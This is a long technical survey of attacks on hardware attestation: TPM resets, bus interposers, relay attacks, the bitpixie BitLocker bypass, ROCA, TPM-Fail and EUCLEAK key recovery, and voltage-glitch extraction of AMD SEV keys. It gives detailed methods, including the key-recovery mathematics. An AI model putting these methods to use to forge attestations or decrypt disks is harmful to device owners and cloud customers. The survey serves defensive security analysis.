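dotat.at's *TPM GPIO fail* (2024), an article by the software engineer Mate Kukri, describes another reset by software, this time only for discrete TPMs on Intel computers. The restart signal comes from Intel's chipset, and software can take control of the pin that carries it. The chipset has a lock to prevent this, which the firmware should set before it starts the operating system. Kukri had not managed to find a device on the market that set the lock correctly, but the article names no tested machines, so the number of vulnerable computers is hard to judge. Intel answered that the fault lay with computer makers' firmware and that its confidential guidance to them covered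 the lock. Kukri (2025), in *GPIO locking is broken on Kaby Lake and possibly other platforms*, reported that many mainboards running the open-source firmware coreboot were vulnerable and that attempts to set the lock on them did not work.

Kukri and Intel also disagreed about a case in which the firmware itself is malicious. Intel's Boot Guard can operate in a mode where the hardware measures the firmware into the TPM but lets any firmware run. Malicious firmware could then reset the TPM and replace its own measurement with the approved one. A lock that the firmware is supposed to set wouldn't prevent this, because malicious firmware could leave it unset. Intel declined to change anything, arguing that the attacker would need physical access and could then attack a discrete TPM anyway. Kukri replied that an owner who has left a laptop unattended wants the measurements in order to find out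 whether someone has replaced the firmware. Intel is right about what an attacker can do, but its argument implies that these measurements can't show whether someone with physical access has replaced the firmware.

Kauer proposed restarting the chain later, from the processor. AMD and Intel processors have an instruction that stops whatever is running, hashes a small piece of code into PCR 17 and starts that code. An ordinary reset sets PCR 17 to all ones, and only this instruction sets it to zero, so an attacker who resets the TPM can't reproduce the approved value. The new chain largely excludes the firmware and boot loader. Sparks objected that anyone who could send arbitrary signals on the bus could imitate the processor's instruction, and began building a board to do it, but ran out of time.

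Han and colleagues got past the remedy differently, by exploiting a flaw in tboot, the most widely used program for starting a system this way on Intel processors. Tboot kept some of its internal pointers in unmeasured memory. They changed those pointers before the computer went to sleep, which made tboot record approved hashes when the computer woke. This worked on four configurations, including two with a TPM 1.2. The tboot project adopted their patch.

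### Changing measurements on the way to the TPM

An attacker can falsify the record without a reset by placing a device called an interposer between the processor and the TPM. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* describes an interposer for TPMs on an I2C bus, another common type of connection between chips. The device can alter everything that passes through it. NCC Group used it to falsify PCR measurements, which the company called trivial.

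The attacker has to keep the true measurements out of the genuine TPM, because adding more values to the PCR would not bring it back to the approved result. If the processor and TPM communicate over a protected session, the processor will detect a missing reply, but the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) describes a way around this. The attacker connects the processor to a second TPM, which may be only a software imitation. The second TPM receives the true measurements and replies correctly, so the processor detects nothing missing. Meanwhile, the attacker sends the approved hashes to the genuine TPM, and later reconnects it to the processor.

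To prevent this, the guidance relies on a root of trust inside the processor's package, which measures the early firmware directly. The root of trust's certificate also identifies the TPM that received the remaining measurements, so a verifier can check that no other TPM was substituted. To guard against resets, the early firmware leaves a marker in the TPM that disappears if the TPM restarts. Only the early firmware can use the key needed to recreate the marker, so an attacker would have to restart the processor as well.

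The guidance's preferred option is to go further and keep all the measurements inside the processor's package, off the bus. The guidance does not cover attackers who open the package, steal the keys in it or exploit unknown bugs in approved firmware. It was still a draft for public comment in May 2026, with a warning not to design products from it, so few if any servers are likely to have these protections yet. The draft also points out that some servers already have a programmable chip between the processor and the TPM. An attacker who took control of that chip over the network could use it as an interposer without physical access to the server.

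### A quote from another machine

In a relay attack, the compromised machine forwards the verifier's nonce to an unaltered machine with a genuine TPM, then sends back that machine's quote and event log. The attacker doesn't tamper with any TPM or PCR. The quote has a correct signature, a fresh nonce and true measurements, but it describes the unaltered machine instead of the compromised one.

Parno named this the cuckoo attack in 2008 in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*. Parno was concerned that a person has no standard way to establish trust in a particular machine's TPM, and that every straightforward method is open to a relay. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink et al., 2017) gives the example of a person using a public kiosk. The user can carry a trusted token that sends the challenge and checks the answer, but that check doesn't show whether the answer came from the kiosk or from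 a computer elsewhere.

One remedy is to bind the TPM to its machine, as network equipment makers do with paired factory certificates. A verifier can also keep a list of which attestation key belongs to which machine and reject quotes signed with the wrong key. Both methods are weaker against an owner, who may be able to move a discrete TPM to another mainboard. The Trusted Computing Group's draft pairs the processor with the TPM, which would reveal such a move.

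A verifier could also set a time limit, since forwarding a message takes time, but TPMs are so slow that the added delay is hard to detect. Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, timed 50 attestations on a desktop PC with an Intel firmware TPM. Producing a quote took 2.1 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 seconds. Two computers in the same building can exchange a message in less than a thousandth of a second, so a relay between them would add a delay over a hundred times smaller than this standard deviation. A limit of a few seconds would therefore stop only a slow relay. To detect a fast one, a verifier would need to take a great many measurements or time a much faster operation.

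Another remedy ties the quote to a secure channel. The attested machine creates a new key pair for the connection and includes a hash of the public key in what the TPM signs. The verifier then uses that key to encrypt everything it sends. A compromised machine can still forward an unaltered machine's quote, but it can't read what follows because the private key is on the unaltered machine. This works well for a verifier that wants to send a secret, such as a password or a customer's data. It is less useful to an inspector who only wants to know what a machine is running, because the unaltered machine can respond accurately to every request over its own secure channel while the altered one next to it runs the workload.

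Parno derived several possible solutions from a formal model of the problem and judged none of them fully satisfying. Hardware has improved since 2008, but a remote verifier still relies on someone else, usually the manufacturer, to establish which TPM is in which machine, and must assume that nobody has changed the pairing since.

### Approved code with a known flaw

In the bitpixie attack, the quote would come from the right machine and the measurements would be true. The attack uses a bug in the Windows boot manager, which unlocks the BitLocker disk and starts Windows. If Windows failed to start, the boot manager could load a recovery system over the network without restarting the computer, but it left the volume master key in memory. According to Neodyme's *Windows BitLocker*, a researcher known as Rairii discovered the bug in August 2022, and Microsoft fixed it late that year.

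The fix protected few people because an attacker can supply the old boot manager, which Secure Boot still allows to run because its Microsoft signature remains valid. The default disk encryption on Windows 11 seals the key to PCRs 7 and 11. PCR 7 records the Secure Boot settings and the certificate that authorised the boot manager, but not which version ran. The old version therefore produces the approved value, and the TPM releases the key. The attacker makes Windows fail to start, and the old boot manager then loads a signed copy of Linux while the key is still in memory. Linux normally prevents even an administrator from reading memory directly in this situation, but Neodyme found a way around that protection, which it considers a best effort at most.

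The attacker needs a keyboard, a network cable and a second computer, and doesn't have to open the laptop. Neodyme demonstrated the attack on fully updated Windows 11 and found that it still worked in 2025. It recommends requiring a PIN at start-up or installing Microsoft's update KB5025885.

Sealing to PCR 4 would have blocked the old boot manager, but also locked users out after every legitimate update unless Windows resealed the key each time. Remote attestation is more flexible because a verifier can check the boot manager's measurement against a list of versions, as with BlackLotus.

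Someone has to compile that list, and *Unmitigated Risk's Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that no public database of known-good TPM measurements exists, although TPMs have been standard for twenty years. Even a perfect database would not have exposed this bug for nearly 17 years, because the flaw had been in the boot manager since October 2005 and the newest approved version contained it. A quote can establish that a machine started approved firmware, but judging whether that firmware is secure depends on what people have found out about it so far.

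### A test with 500 tampered sessions

Gedela and Yaswanth's anti-cheat system for online games on Linux, published in September 2026, shows how much a good test result depends on the choice of attacks. Before a game can connect, the player's computer must send a quote and a log of the programs it has run, and the server compares them with approved values. The researchers staged 500 sessions on one desktop PC, 100 for each of five kinds of tampering: replacing a program, shortening the log, duplicating log entries, resending an old quote, and using a software imitation of a TPM. The server rejected all 500.

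These decisions were correct, which is good evidence that the server's checks work as intended. Repeating each scripted attack 100 times adds little evidence, because a hash that fails to match once will fail every time. The 500 sessions also included no untampered computers, so a server that rejected everyone would have had the same detection rate, and the rate does not measure how often the server rejects honest players.

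The researchers did not test a relay. The imitation TPM failed because it had no manufacturer's certificate, but in a relay the quote comes from a genuine TPM that has one. A player with two computers could perhaps register the unaltered one and forward the server's requests to it while cheating on the other. The server allows 30 seconds for an answer, which is plenty of time, and the published design has no obvious way to tell the two computers apart. The researchers exclude physical attacks on the bus and did not try to reset the TPM. Their PC had a firmware TPM, so most of the resets described above would not have applied, but the one that used sleep might have.

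In a separate trial of six attacks on a demonstration game, the server blocked four. The other two, which changed the game in memory after it had started, succeeded, as the researchers had predicted. Sparks had demonstrated the same limit in 2007 by changing one bit of a running login program after it had been measured, so that it accepted wrong passwords.

Other attestation researchers make similar assumptions. In *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026) present a system that uses a TPM to report signs of Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by accessing it repeatedly. They assume that nobody can compromise the TPM and that the attacker has no physical access. The second assumption does not hold for a cheating gamer, who, unlike most intruders, has physical access to the machine.

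## Recovering TPM signing keys: ROCA, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK

In October 2017 five researchers announced ROCA, a flaw in Infineon chips, including TPMs, that let anyone compute a chip's private key from its public key. The attackers in the previous section needed a genuine TPM to sign for them, but someone with a copy of the attestation key can sign quotes on any computer. TPM-Fail (2019) recovers signing keys from the time a TPM takes to sign, and EUCLEAK (2024) recovers them from the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off while signing.

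### ROCA: primes with a pattern

An RSA key pair starts with two large secret primes, p and q. The public key contains their product, N, and anyone who can factor N can compute the private key. Factoring N is impractical on ordinary computers if N has 2,048 bits and the device chose the primes at random.

Infineon's chips left too little to chance. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, had no access to Infineon's code, so they studied keys exported from its smartcards. When they divided the primes by small numbers, some remainders came up more often than they should have. They worked out that every prime had the form

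p = u × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

Here "mod M" means the remainder after division by M, which is fixed and known. For 2,048-bit keys, M is the product of the first 126 primes. Only u and a vary between primes, so a 1,024-bit prime of this form contains only about 309 bits of randomness, 53 from u and 256 from a. Infineon probably chose the form because it speeds up key generation on a slow chip.

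The pattern also shows up in the public key. For example, when divided by 210, the product of the first four primes, powers of 65537 leave only 12 different remainders, while large primes in general can leave any of 48. Multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power, so N leaves one of the same 12 remainders. About a quarter of ordinary keys would pass this test by chance, but with the full M practically none would. The full test takes microseconds, and it made no mistakes when Nemec and colleagues ran it on three million keys from the faulty library and a million ordinary ones.

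To find the primes, the researchers adapted Don Coppersmith's method, which computes a whole prime from about half of its bits. A correct guess of a gives the prime's remainder after division by M, which provides 971 bits of information when the method needs only 512. But a has far too many possible values to try. They therefore replaced M with one of its divisors, a 553-bit number for which the powers of 65537 leave far fewer different remainders. For a 2,048-bit key, this reduced the search to about 21 billion guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

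| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Cost on rented computers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> years | Out of reach |

On average, the search takes half as long and costs half as much as in the worst case. The work is easy to split across processors, so a thousand cores would factor a 2,048-bit key in seven weeks or less. Keys of 3,072 bits are harder to factor than longer ones because the library used the same M for them as for 2,048-bit keys, so more of each prime is random.

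The researchers factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1,024 bits. Factoring a random 2,048-bit key would have taken too much computation, so they generated 137,000 keys on a smartcard, picked the 24 whose factors they knew the search would reach earliest, and factored each within a week. The 141-year figure is extrapolated from such runs, which is fairly safe because the search only repeats the same step.

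TPMs use 2,048-bit RSA keys, and the older TPM 1.2 standard supports no other RSA key length. Of 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues examined, 10 had a TPM that produced weak keys. Every Infineon TPM in their sample from 2013 or later produced them, under both versions of the standard. The sample is small, but the same library was in passports, identity cards and login tokens, and the researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. In Estonia, 55% of the identity-card keys they sampled were weak, which implied hundreds of thousands of weak cards. They expected replacement to be slow. The library was often stored in read-only memory, and a laptop's TPM is nearly impossible to replace on its own, so they thought organisations would have to replace whole laptops.

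The damage depends on which of a TPM's keys an attacker factors. Factoring either the attestation key or the endorsement key is enough to forge quotes. The storage root key encrypts whatever the TPM keeps outside its own memory, which can include attestation keys and sealed disk secrets. Nemec and colleagues concluded that a thief who factored this key could decrypt a BitLocker disk protected by a TPM and PIN, without the TPM checking the PIN. They inferred the consequences from how TPMs use these keys. They did not try the attack, partly because of the cost, and they report no factored key from a TPM.

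The attacker needs only the public key. No public directory lists TPM public keys, but an owner can read them from the machine, and a verifier routinely receives the public attestation key. The verifier can also run the microsecond test and reject any key that has the pattern.

### How ECDSA signs, and why k must stay secret

TPM 2.0 can also sign with ECDSA, which uses points on an elliptic curve instead of large primes. Adding k copies of a point P gives a new point, kP, and nobody can feasibly work out k from P and kP. Everyone uses the same P, and its multiples repeat after n steps, where n is a known prime of about 256 bits. The private key is a random number d below n, and the public key is the point dP.

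To sign a message m, the TPM takes three steps:

1. It picks a new random number k between 1 and n − 1.
2. It computes the point kP and takes its first coordinate, modulo n, as r.
3. It computes s = (H(m) + d·r) / k (mod n), where H(m) is the hash of the message.

The signature is the pair (r, s). Dividing by k modulo n means finding the number that gives H(m) + d·r when multiplied by k, ignoring multiples of n.

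Cryptographers call k a nonce too, but unlike the verifier's nonce it has to stay secret. Anyone who learns the k behind a single signature can rearrange step 3 and compute the private key:

d = (s·k − H(m)) / r (mod n)

*Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), which describes an attack on ECDSA through a chip's power consumption, notes that an attacker can recover the key by exploiting any reuse of the nonce k, any bias in it, or knowledge of part of it.

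### What the signing time revealed

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues timed signatures on eight computers. Five had Intel's firmware TPM, and the others had discrete TPMs from STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton. They wrote a driver that counted the main processor's clock cycles from when it sent a command until the TPM finished. The main processor runs much faster than a TPM, so this count measures the TPM's timing very precisely.

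On Intel's firmware TPM, the signing times fell into separate clusters. The researchers first used private keys they knew, so they could calculate k for every signature, and found that the faster clusters contained the smaller values of k. Intel's code evidently processed k four bits at a time and skipped any groups of zeros at the start. On one desktop PC, a signature took about 130 milliseconds, and each skipped group saved roughly one millisecond. The STMicroelectronics chip seemed to process k one bit at a time, so every leading zero saved a little time.

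A fast signature therefore tells the attacker that k begins with zeros, or in other words that k is unusually small. To use this, the attacker multiplies both sides of step 3 by k, which gives s·k = H(m) + d·r, then divides by s and moves everything to one side:

k + A·d + B = 0 (mod n), where A = −r/s and B = −H(m)/s

The attacker can calculate A and B from the message and the signature, which leaves k and d unknown. Each additional signature brings one new equation and one new unknown, its own k, so any value of d satisfies all the equations for some set of ks. But only the right d is likely to make k small in every fast signature.

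A small example leaves out the curve and uses n = 97 and the private key d = 29. The attacker sees three fast signatures and knows from the timing that each k is below 16.

| H(m) | r | s | The equation, solved for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 21 | k = 25d + 56 (mod 97) |
| 7 | 10 | 33 | k = 15d + 59 (mod 97) |
| 13 | 3 | 25 | k = 4d + 82 (mod 97) |

The first equation leaves 15 possible values of d, one for each k from 1 to 15. Only 10, 29 and 68 also make k small in the second equation. In the third, 10 gives k = 25 and 68 gives k = 63, which are both too large. 29 gives k = 4, so the private key must be 29.

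### Finding the key with a lattice

A 256-bit key has too many candidates to list one by one, so Moghimi and colleagues used a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. Every point is a sum of whole-number multiples of a few starting vectors. They built these vectors from n and from the As and Bs of the fast signatures, so that each candidate d has a matching point whose coordinates are the ks it implies. A wrong d gives coordinates scattered over the whole range up to n, but the right d gives only small ones, so its point lies unusually close to the centre of the grid.

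Finding the closest point in a large grid is hard in general, but standard algorithms get near enough in grids of this size. They repeatedly combine the starting vectors into shorter ones that describe the same grid. With enough fast signatures, one of the resulting vectors is the wanted point, and the attacker can read d from one of its coordinates. The attacker can then check d by multiplying P by it and comparing the result with the public key.

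A random k starts with four zero bits about once in 16 signatures, so 1,300 signatures contain about 81 useful ones. Each gives four bits of information about the 256-bit key, or about 325 bits in total. In theory 64 useful signatures would be enough to recover the key, but the lattice algorithms work better with some surplus.

The measurements fit this estimate well. With 78 useful signatures, or 312 bits, the attack succeeded 92% of the time, and finding 78 takes about 1,248 signatures. For ECSchnorr, a related signature scheme that TPMs also support, 65 useful signatures, or 260 bits, were enough. Using only ECDSA signatures whose k starts with eight zero bits reduced the number needed to 34, but only about one signature in 256 qualifies, so the attacker had to collect about 8,700.

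According to the TPM-Fail abstract, the Intel attack needs about 1,300 observations and takes under two minutes. But the test machine produced about 385 signatures a minute, so collecting 1,248 signatures would take a little over three minutes, and the paper's results table lists four.

### From administrator to network client

| Attacker's position | TPM | Scheme | Signatures | Collection time |
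|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator on the machine | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator on the machine | Intel firmware TPM | ECSchnorr | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Administrator on the machine | STMicroelectronics chip | ECDSA | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user on the machine | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Client on the same network | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

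An ordinary user cannot install the special driver, and the measurements are noisier without it. The attacker makes up for this by collecting more signatures and keeping only the clearest.

The network attack targeted a VPN server that used its TPM to prove its identity. The attacking client repeatedly started a connection, timed the server's signed reply and disconnected. After about 45,000 of these handshakes, Moghimi and colleagues had the server's private key and could have impersonated the server. The attack required no account on the server and no access to the building. However, a single fast switch connected the two computers, and delays on a busier or longer route would make the attack harder.

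The researchers had created all these keys on their own machines. In some tests the TPM generated the key internally, so they didn't know it beforehand and checked their result against the public key. The VPN server's key was an attestation key, but its certificate was self-signed rather than issued by a manufacturer. They did not recover an endorsement key. Measuring how long signatures take could not normally reveal one, because TPMs do not use endorsement keys to sign quotes.

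The ECSchnorr measurements are the most relevant to attestation, because the researchers made them with the TPM's quote command. Every quote such a TPM signed leaked a little about its key. To get the key, an owner could request a thousand quotes and time them, without opening the case.

### The fixes for TPM-Fail

Moghimi and colleagues told Intel about the flaw on 1 February 2019. Eleven days later, Intel replied that its firmware TPM contained an outdated version of Intel's own cryptographic library. Three of the four TPM-Fail researchers had helped report similar leaks in earlier versions of that library in 2018. Intel published a firmware update on 12 November, nine months after the report. STMicroelectronics learned of its flaw on 15 May 2019 and later sent the researchers an improved TPM. By 12 September, they had tested it and found it resistant to the attack. The full paper appeared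 at USENIX Security in 2020.

It is less clear what happened to STMicroelectronics chips already in use. The Register reported that, according to the researchers, the company had issued a new chip. That would protect only people who bought new machines. Help Net Security's *Intel releases updates to plug TPM-FAIL flaws, foil ZombieLoad v2 attacks* reported firmware updates instead. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-16863 Detail* lists devices from before 12 September 2019 as vulnerable.

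The usual remedy is code that takes the same time for every k. An operating system could also delay each reply until a fixed time has passed, which would stop ordinary users and network clients from timing the TPM, but not an owner who controls the operating system.

The Nuvoton TPM computed ECDSA signatures in constant time. Infineon's did not, but the researchers found no link between its timing and either the leading zeros or the number of ones in the nonce k, and found no way to exploit the variation.

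### EUCLEAK: listening to the division

Five years later, Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found a leak in Infineon's ECDSA code. It occurs in the third step of signing, where the chip has to divide by k. Infineon's library does this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of ordinary divisions with remainder. For n = 97 and k = 5, the series is:

- 97 divided by 5 is 19, remainder 2
- 5 divided by 2 is 2, remainder 1
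- 2 divided by 1 is 2, remainder 0

The results 19, 2 and 2 are enough to reconstruct k, because 19 + 1/(2 + 1/2) = 97/5. On Infineon's chips, the time for each division depends partly on its result. A small electromagnetic probe held over the chip picks up the individual divisions, and their timing narrows the possible results enough for a computer to find the input number.

To protect k, Infineon's chip multiplies it by a random number, the mask, before the division, so the attacker recovers only the product. But the mask is just 32 bits long, and a computer can find it in seconds. With all of k, the attacker can compute the private key from a single signature, whereas TPM-Fail had to combine dozens.

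The mask may also explain the Infineon result from 2019. Moghimi and colleagues tested an SLB 9670, which is on Roche's list of affected models. If the variation in timing came from the division, it would have depended on the masked product, so a search for a link with k would have found nothing.

Roche recovered keys from two devices. The first was a Feitian smartcard that could be loaded with known keys, which helped in working out the method. The second was a YubiKey 5Ci, a widely used login token, whose key Roche did not know. Recovery succeeded with five of 200 signatures from the YubiKey. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that was probably unnecessary. Recording took a few minutes, and Roche estimated that an attacker would need the device for less than an hour, assuming a reliable way to open and reseal it. The analysis took a day, most of it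 manual work that could be automated.

The evidence on TPMs is weaker. Roche recorded the signal from a recent Infineon TPM on an evaluation board while the chip checked signatures, which involves a similar division of a number that isn't secret. The signal appeared to show the same series of steps, with about the expected number of them. Roche did not extract a key from the TPM and acknowledged that the recording did not prove an exploitable leak.

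Even so, the report's conclusions list all Infineon TPMs from the SLB 96xx models onward as confirmed cases, and the web page of Roche's company, NinjaLab, describes all existing versions as affected. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, but it developed a patch that makes the mask as long as k and offered to send NinjaLab a patched TPM for testing. That offer suggests the unpatched TPMs had the flaw. The claim is probably right, but this work did not demonstrate the theft of a key from a TPM.

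Infineon had a working patch by July 2024. Roche declined Infineon's offer to test it because confirming the change without the source code would have been hard, and left the check to the certification laboratory. In most products the cryptographic library cannot be updated after sale, so vulnerable devices stay vulnerable until someone replaces them. A spokesperson for Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, quoted in heise online's *EUCLEAK*, said some products could be updated and others might need to be handled through risk management.

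The need for physical access makes the attack less of a concern for most users, and Roche still recommends using an affected login token rather than none. But it doesn't stop an owner who wants to forge reports about their own server, because the owner already has the chip, can request signatures from it at any time, and doesn't have to put it back unnoticed.

### What the certificates had promised

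Independent laboratories had certified chips with each of the three flaws. Under the main scheme, the international Common Criteria, a manufacturer states its security requirements and an accredited laboratory checks the product against them. A certificate can take years to obtain and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

The STMicroelectronics TPM was certified to Common Criteria level EAL4+, under requirements that explicitly included resistance to timing attacks. It also met level 2 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard. Infineon's faulty RSA library was in products certified to EAL5+, a higher level. The code that EUCLEAK exploits passed through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations in 14 years.

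Janovsky and colleagues point out that the scheme focuses on the development process, assuming that a sound process usually produces a secure product. It is also unclear how much of the code the laboratories see. Nemec and colleagues reported that Infineon supplied its RSA library for certification only in compiled form, but Roche wrote that laboratories have the source code during an evaluation. They may have been referring to different kinds of evaluation.

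Identifying which certified products contain a flaw can also be hard, because the certification documents are long and unstructured and the links between products are unclear. Janovsky and colleagues built software that searches these documents and matches certified products to known vulnerabilities.

A verifier who accepts a manufacturer's certificate for an attestation key relies on the chip to keep that key secret, and for years these certified chips did not do so reliably. These cases do not show that certification is worthless, since nobody knows how many flaws the laboratories caught before sale.

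### After a key has leaked

A quote forged with a stolen attestation key can pass every check in the first section's list if the forger attaches a matching event log. Unlike an attacker who resets the TPM, the forger doesn't have to repeat the attack each time the machine starts, and the machine can run any firmware.

If a verifier keeps a list of which key belongs to which machine, a key stolen from one server cannot produce reports for another. To forge reports for a thousand servers, their owner would have to extract a thousand keys, at up to an hour each with EUCLEAK or an average of about $20,000 each with ROCA at 2017 prices. Extracting the keys by timing the quotes would be much cheaper, because software can do it on all the machines at once.

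Red Hat's *CVE-2019-11090* recommends installing the manufacturer's firmware update to remedy TPM-Fail. The update stops the leak but doesn't change the private key d, so an attacker who already has d can still use it. An attacker who recorded signatures and their timing before the update can also do the lattice calculation afterwards.

Repairing the damage requires a new key, a certificate for it, and a verifier that rejects the old key. After TPM-Fail, this is fairly easy on a PC because the TPM can generate a new attestation key and prove its origin with the endorsement key, which the timing did not expose. If the manufacturer certified the attestation key in the factory, as some makers of network equipment do, it also has to certify the replacement. With ROCA, the weak key could be the endorsement key. Nemec and colleagues describe the endorsement key as permanent, so a TPM with a weak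 one would have to be replaced.

The verifier also has to know which keys to refuse. It can recognize every key weakened by ROCA from the key's pattern, but extracting a key through timing or electromagnetic recordings leaves no trace on the key or the chip. A cautious verifier therefore rejects every key that existed on a vulnerable TPM before the fix, including those that never leaked. The same problem arises with keys researchers have extracted from AMD processors by voltage glitching.

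If the owner is the suspect, they can delay the update until they have extracted the key. The TPM's statement that it now runs fixed firmware doesn't help if it was signed with the old key. If a key may have leaked in March, the quotes signed with it since then no longer prove what the machine was running, even if all of them were accurate.

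## Extracting attestation keys from AMD server processors

AMD's server processors can sign reports about their own firmware without a TPM. Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues extracted the signing keys with a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash-chip programmer (*One Glitch to Rule Them All*, 2021). Their work is the closest demonstrated precedent for forging the attestation of a data-centre chip.

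### Encrypted virtual machines

A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one server. Each behaves like a separate computer, and a program called the hypervisor manages them all. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read every virtual machine's memory. AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016 to prevent this. SEV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a different key, and only the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor inside the chip, can access the keys. A later version, SEV-SNP, also stops the hypervisor from altering or rearranging the encrypted memory.

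Customers can't see the server, so they want evidence before they send it anything secret. In a talk also called *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Jacob (2021) say customers ask whether the virtual machine is running on a genuine AMD system with SEV protection in place. The Secure Processor provides evidence of this by hashing the virtual machine's initial contents and signing a report that contains the hash. The customer then fetches the certificate for that chip's key from an AMD server and checks the signature.

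AMD calls the original signing key the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). Unlike a TPM's endorsement key, which cannot sign quotes, the CEK authenticates the platform directly, so anyone who extracts it can forge attestation reports without further steps.

The attestation report contains a hash of the customer's software, but it identifies the Secure Processor's own firmware only by version number. Altered firmware with the right version number therefore leaves the report unchanged.

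### The Secure Processor's boot chain

The Secure Processor starts in three steps:

1. It runs code from read-only memory (ROM) inside the chip. This code loads AMD's public key from the flash chip on the mainboard, hashes it, and compares the result with a hash in the ROM.
2. The ROM code uses the public key to check the signature on a small operating system, also in flash, and starts it.
3. The operating system checks and loads the SEV firmware, which produces the attestation reports.

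The public key in the first step is AMD's root key for that generation of processors, and the certificates for the endorsement keys lead back to it. If the ROM code accepts the wrong key in that step, the later signature checks can all work correctly and still approve an attacker's firmware.

### Making the comparison fail

A processor needs a steady supply voltage to compute correctly. If the voltage drops for a moment, the processor may corrupt an instruction or skip it. Most such errors are useless to an attacker, since they crash the chip or change nothing. Buhren and colleagues wanted to cause an error just as the ROM code compares the two hashes, so that the code would accept a wrong key.

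The researchers first replaced AMD's public key in the flash chip with their own and signed their own software with it. They then used the voltage regulator, a separate chip on the mainboard that receives commands from the processor over exposed wires. Their microcontroller sent the regulator a command to lower the voltage and, almost immediately afterward, another to return it to normal.

The microcontroller timed the drop by monitoring the flash chip's traffic, which pauses while the ROM code checks the key. Further reads from flash meant that the processor had accepted the key. If the reads stopped, the microcontroller restarted the processor and tried again. The researchers didn't need a software bug or any knowledge of the ROM code.

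An attempt took about three seconds, which allowed more than 1,100 an hour. For each processor, the researchers spent about half an hour narrowing down the timing and depth of the drop by hand. An automatic search then produced a first success within six hours. With the final settings they got these results:

| Processor | Generation | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 | Zen 1 | 36 | 18,309 | 0.197% |
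| EPYC 7272 | Zen 2 | 6 | 3,467 | 0.173% |
| EPYC 72F3 | Zen 3 | 6 | 4,653 | 0.129% |

The researchers give average waits of 13.5 minutes for Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes for Zen 3, but at their rate of attempts, the counts in the table imply about 27 and 41 minutes. These figures are rough because the successes were not spread evenly over time, and six successes are few for estimating a rate. Even the longest average wait is under an hour, and the attack runs unattended.

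The researchers could prepare a system with a Zen 3 processor for the attack in under four hours. Developing the attack took far longer. They made 486,695 attempts on the Zen 3 chip in total, equivalent to almost 18 days of continuous running.

AMD can't fix the comparison in chips it has already sold, because nobody can rewrite the ROM after manufacture. Updating the flash chip doesn't help either, since the ROM code runs before anything in flash.

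Future chips could resist the attack better, though Buhren and colleagues doubt that protecting the voltage regulator would be enough. An attacker could replace the regulator if AMD authenticated the commands sent to it, or cause errors with electromagnetic pulses if AMD moved it inside the processor. They see more promise in adding circuits that detect voltage drops, on which Nvidia has a patent, and in writing ROM code that repeats its critical checks. They caution that a detector might miss some kinds of drop.

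### What they extracted

Buhren had already helped extract CEKs from three EPYC processors, as *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) describes. That attack used flaws in the Secure Processor's firmware that only the first generation, Zen 1, had. The voltage glitch works without such flaws, and Buhren and colleagues used it to extract the secrets behind the CEKs of all three processors in the table. They also extracted the secrets behind the Zen 3 chip's newer, versioned keys. As proof, they signed the title of their paper, and anyone could check the signatures with the public keys on AMD's server.

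On a Zen 2 system they also installed altered SEV firmware. Customers can forbid SEV's debugging commands, one of which decrypts a virtual machine's memory. The altered firmware ignored that setting and decrypted the memory. Because the virtual machine's own measurement stays the same, the customer's check of the report would still succeed.

### One chip's key, another chip's data

A cloud company sometimes moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. Under SEV-SNP, the customer can let a migration agent handle this. The agent is a second virtual machine that receives the key to the first one's exported memory. The attestation report includes the agent's measurement so that the customer can verify the agent. An attacker who has extracted an endorsement key can forge a report that makes a malicious agent look like the approved one. The malicious agent then decrypts the customer's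 memory without the attacker ever touching the server that held it.

In 2021 AMD played down the practical risk because the attack needs physical access to a server. Buhren replied that the attacker can use any EPYC chip of the same generation and could buy one, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. Buhren is right about the design, because a valid signature shows that a genuine AMD chip made the report but does not show where the chip is. The evidence for SEV-SNP is less complete than for the older versions. The researchers published working code for the migration attack on SEV and its first extension, but for SEV-SNP they extracted the keys and described how the attack would proceed.

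The key from the purchased chip helps the attacker only if the customer accepts any genuine AMD processor. Each chip has a unique identifier, so a list of approved chips would force the attacker to extract a key from each one, as with TPMs. Few cloud customers are likely to have such a list, but an inspector might insist on one.

### Keys that change with the firmware

The CEK never changes, and AMD can't revoke it. After the 2019 extraction, new firmware could fix the vulnerability but could not invalidate keys already stolen. SEV-SNP therefore introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which differs by chip and firmware version. A customer can require a recent version and so reject any key that leaked from an older one.

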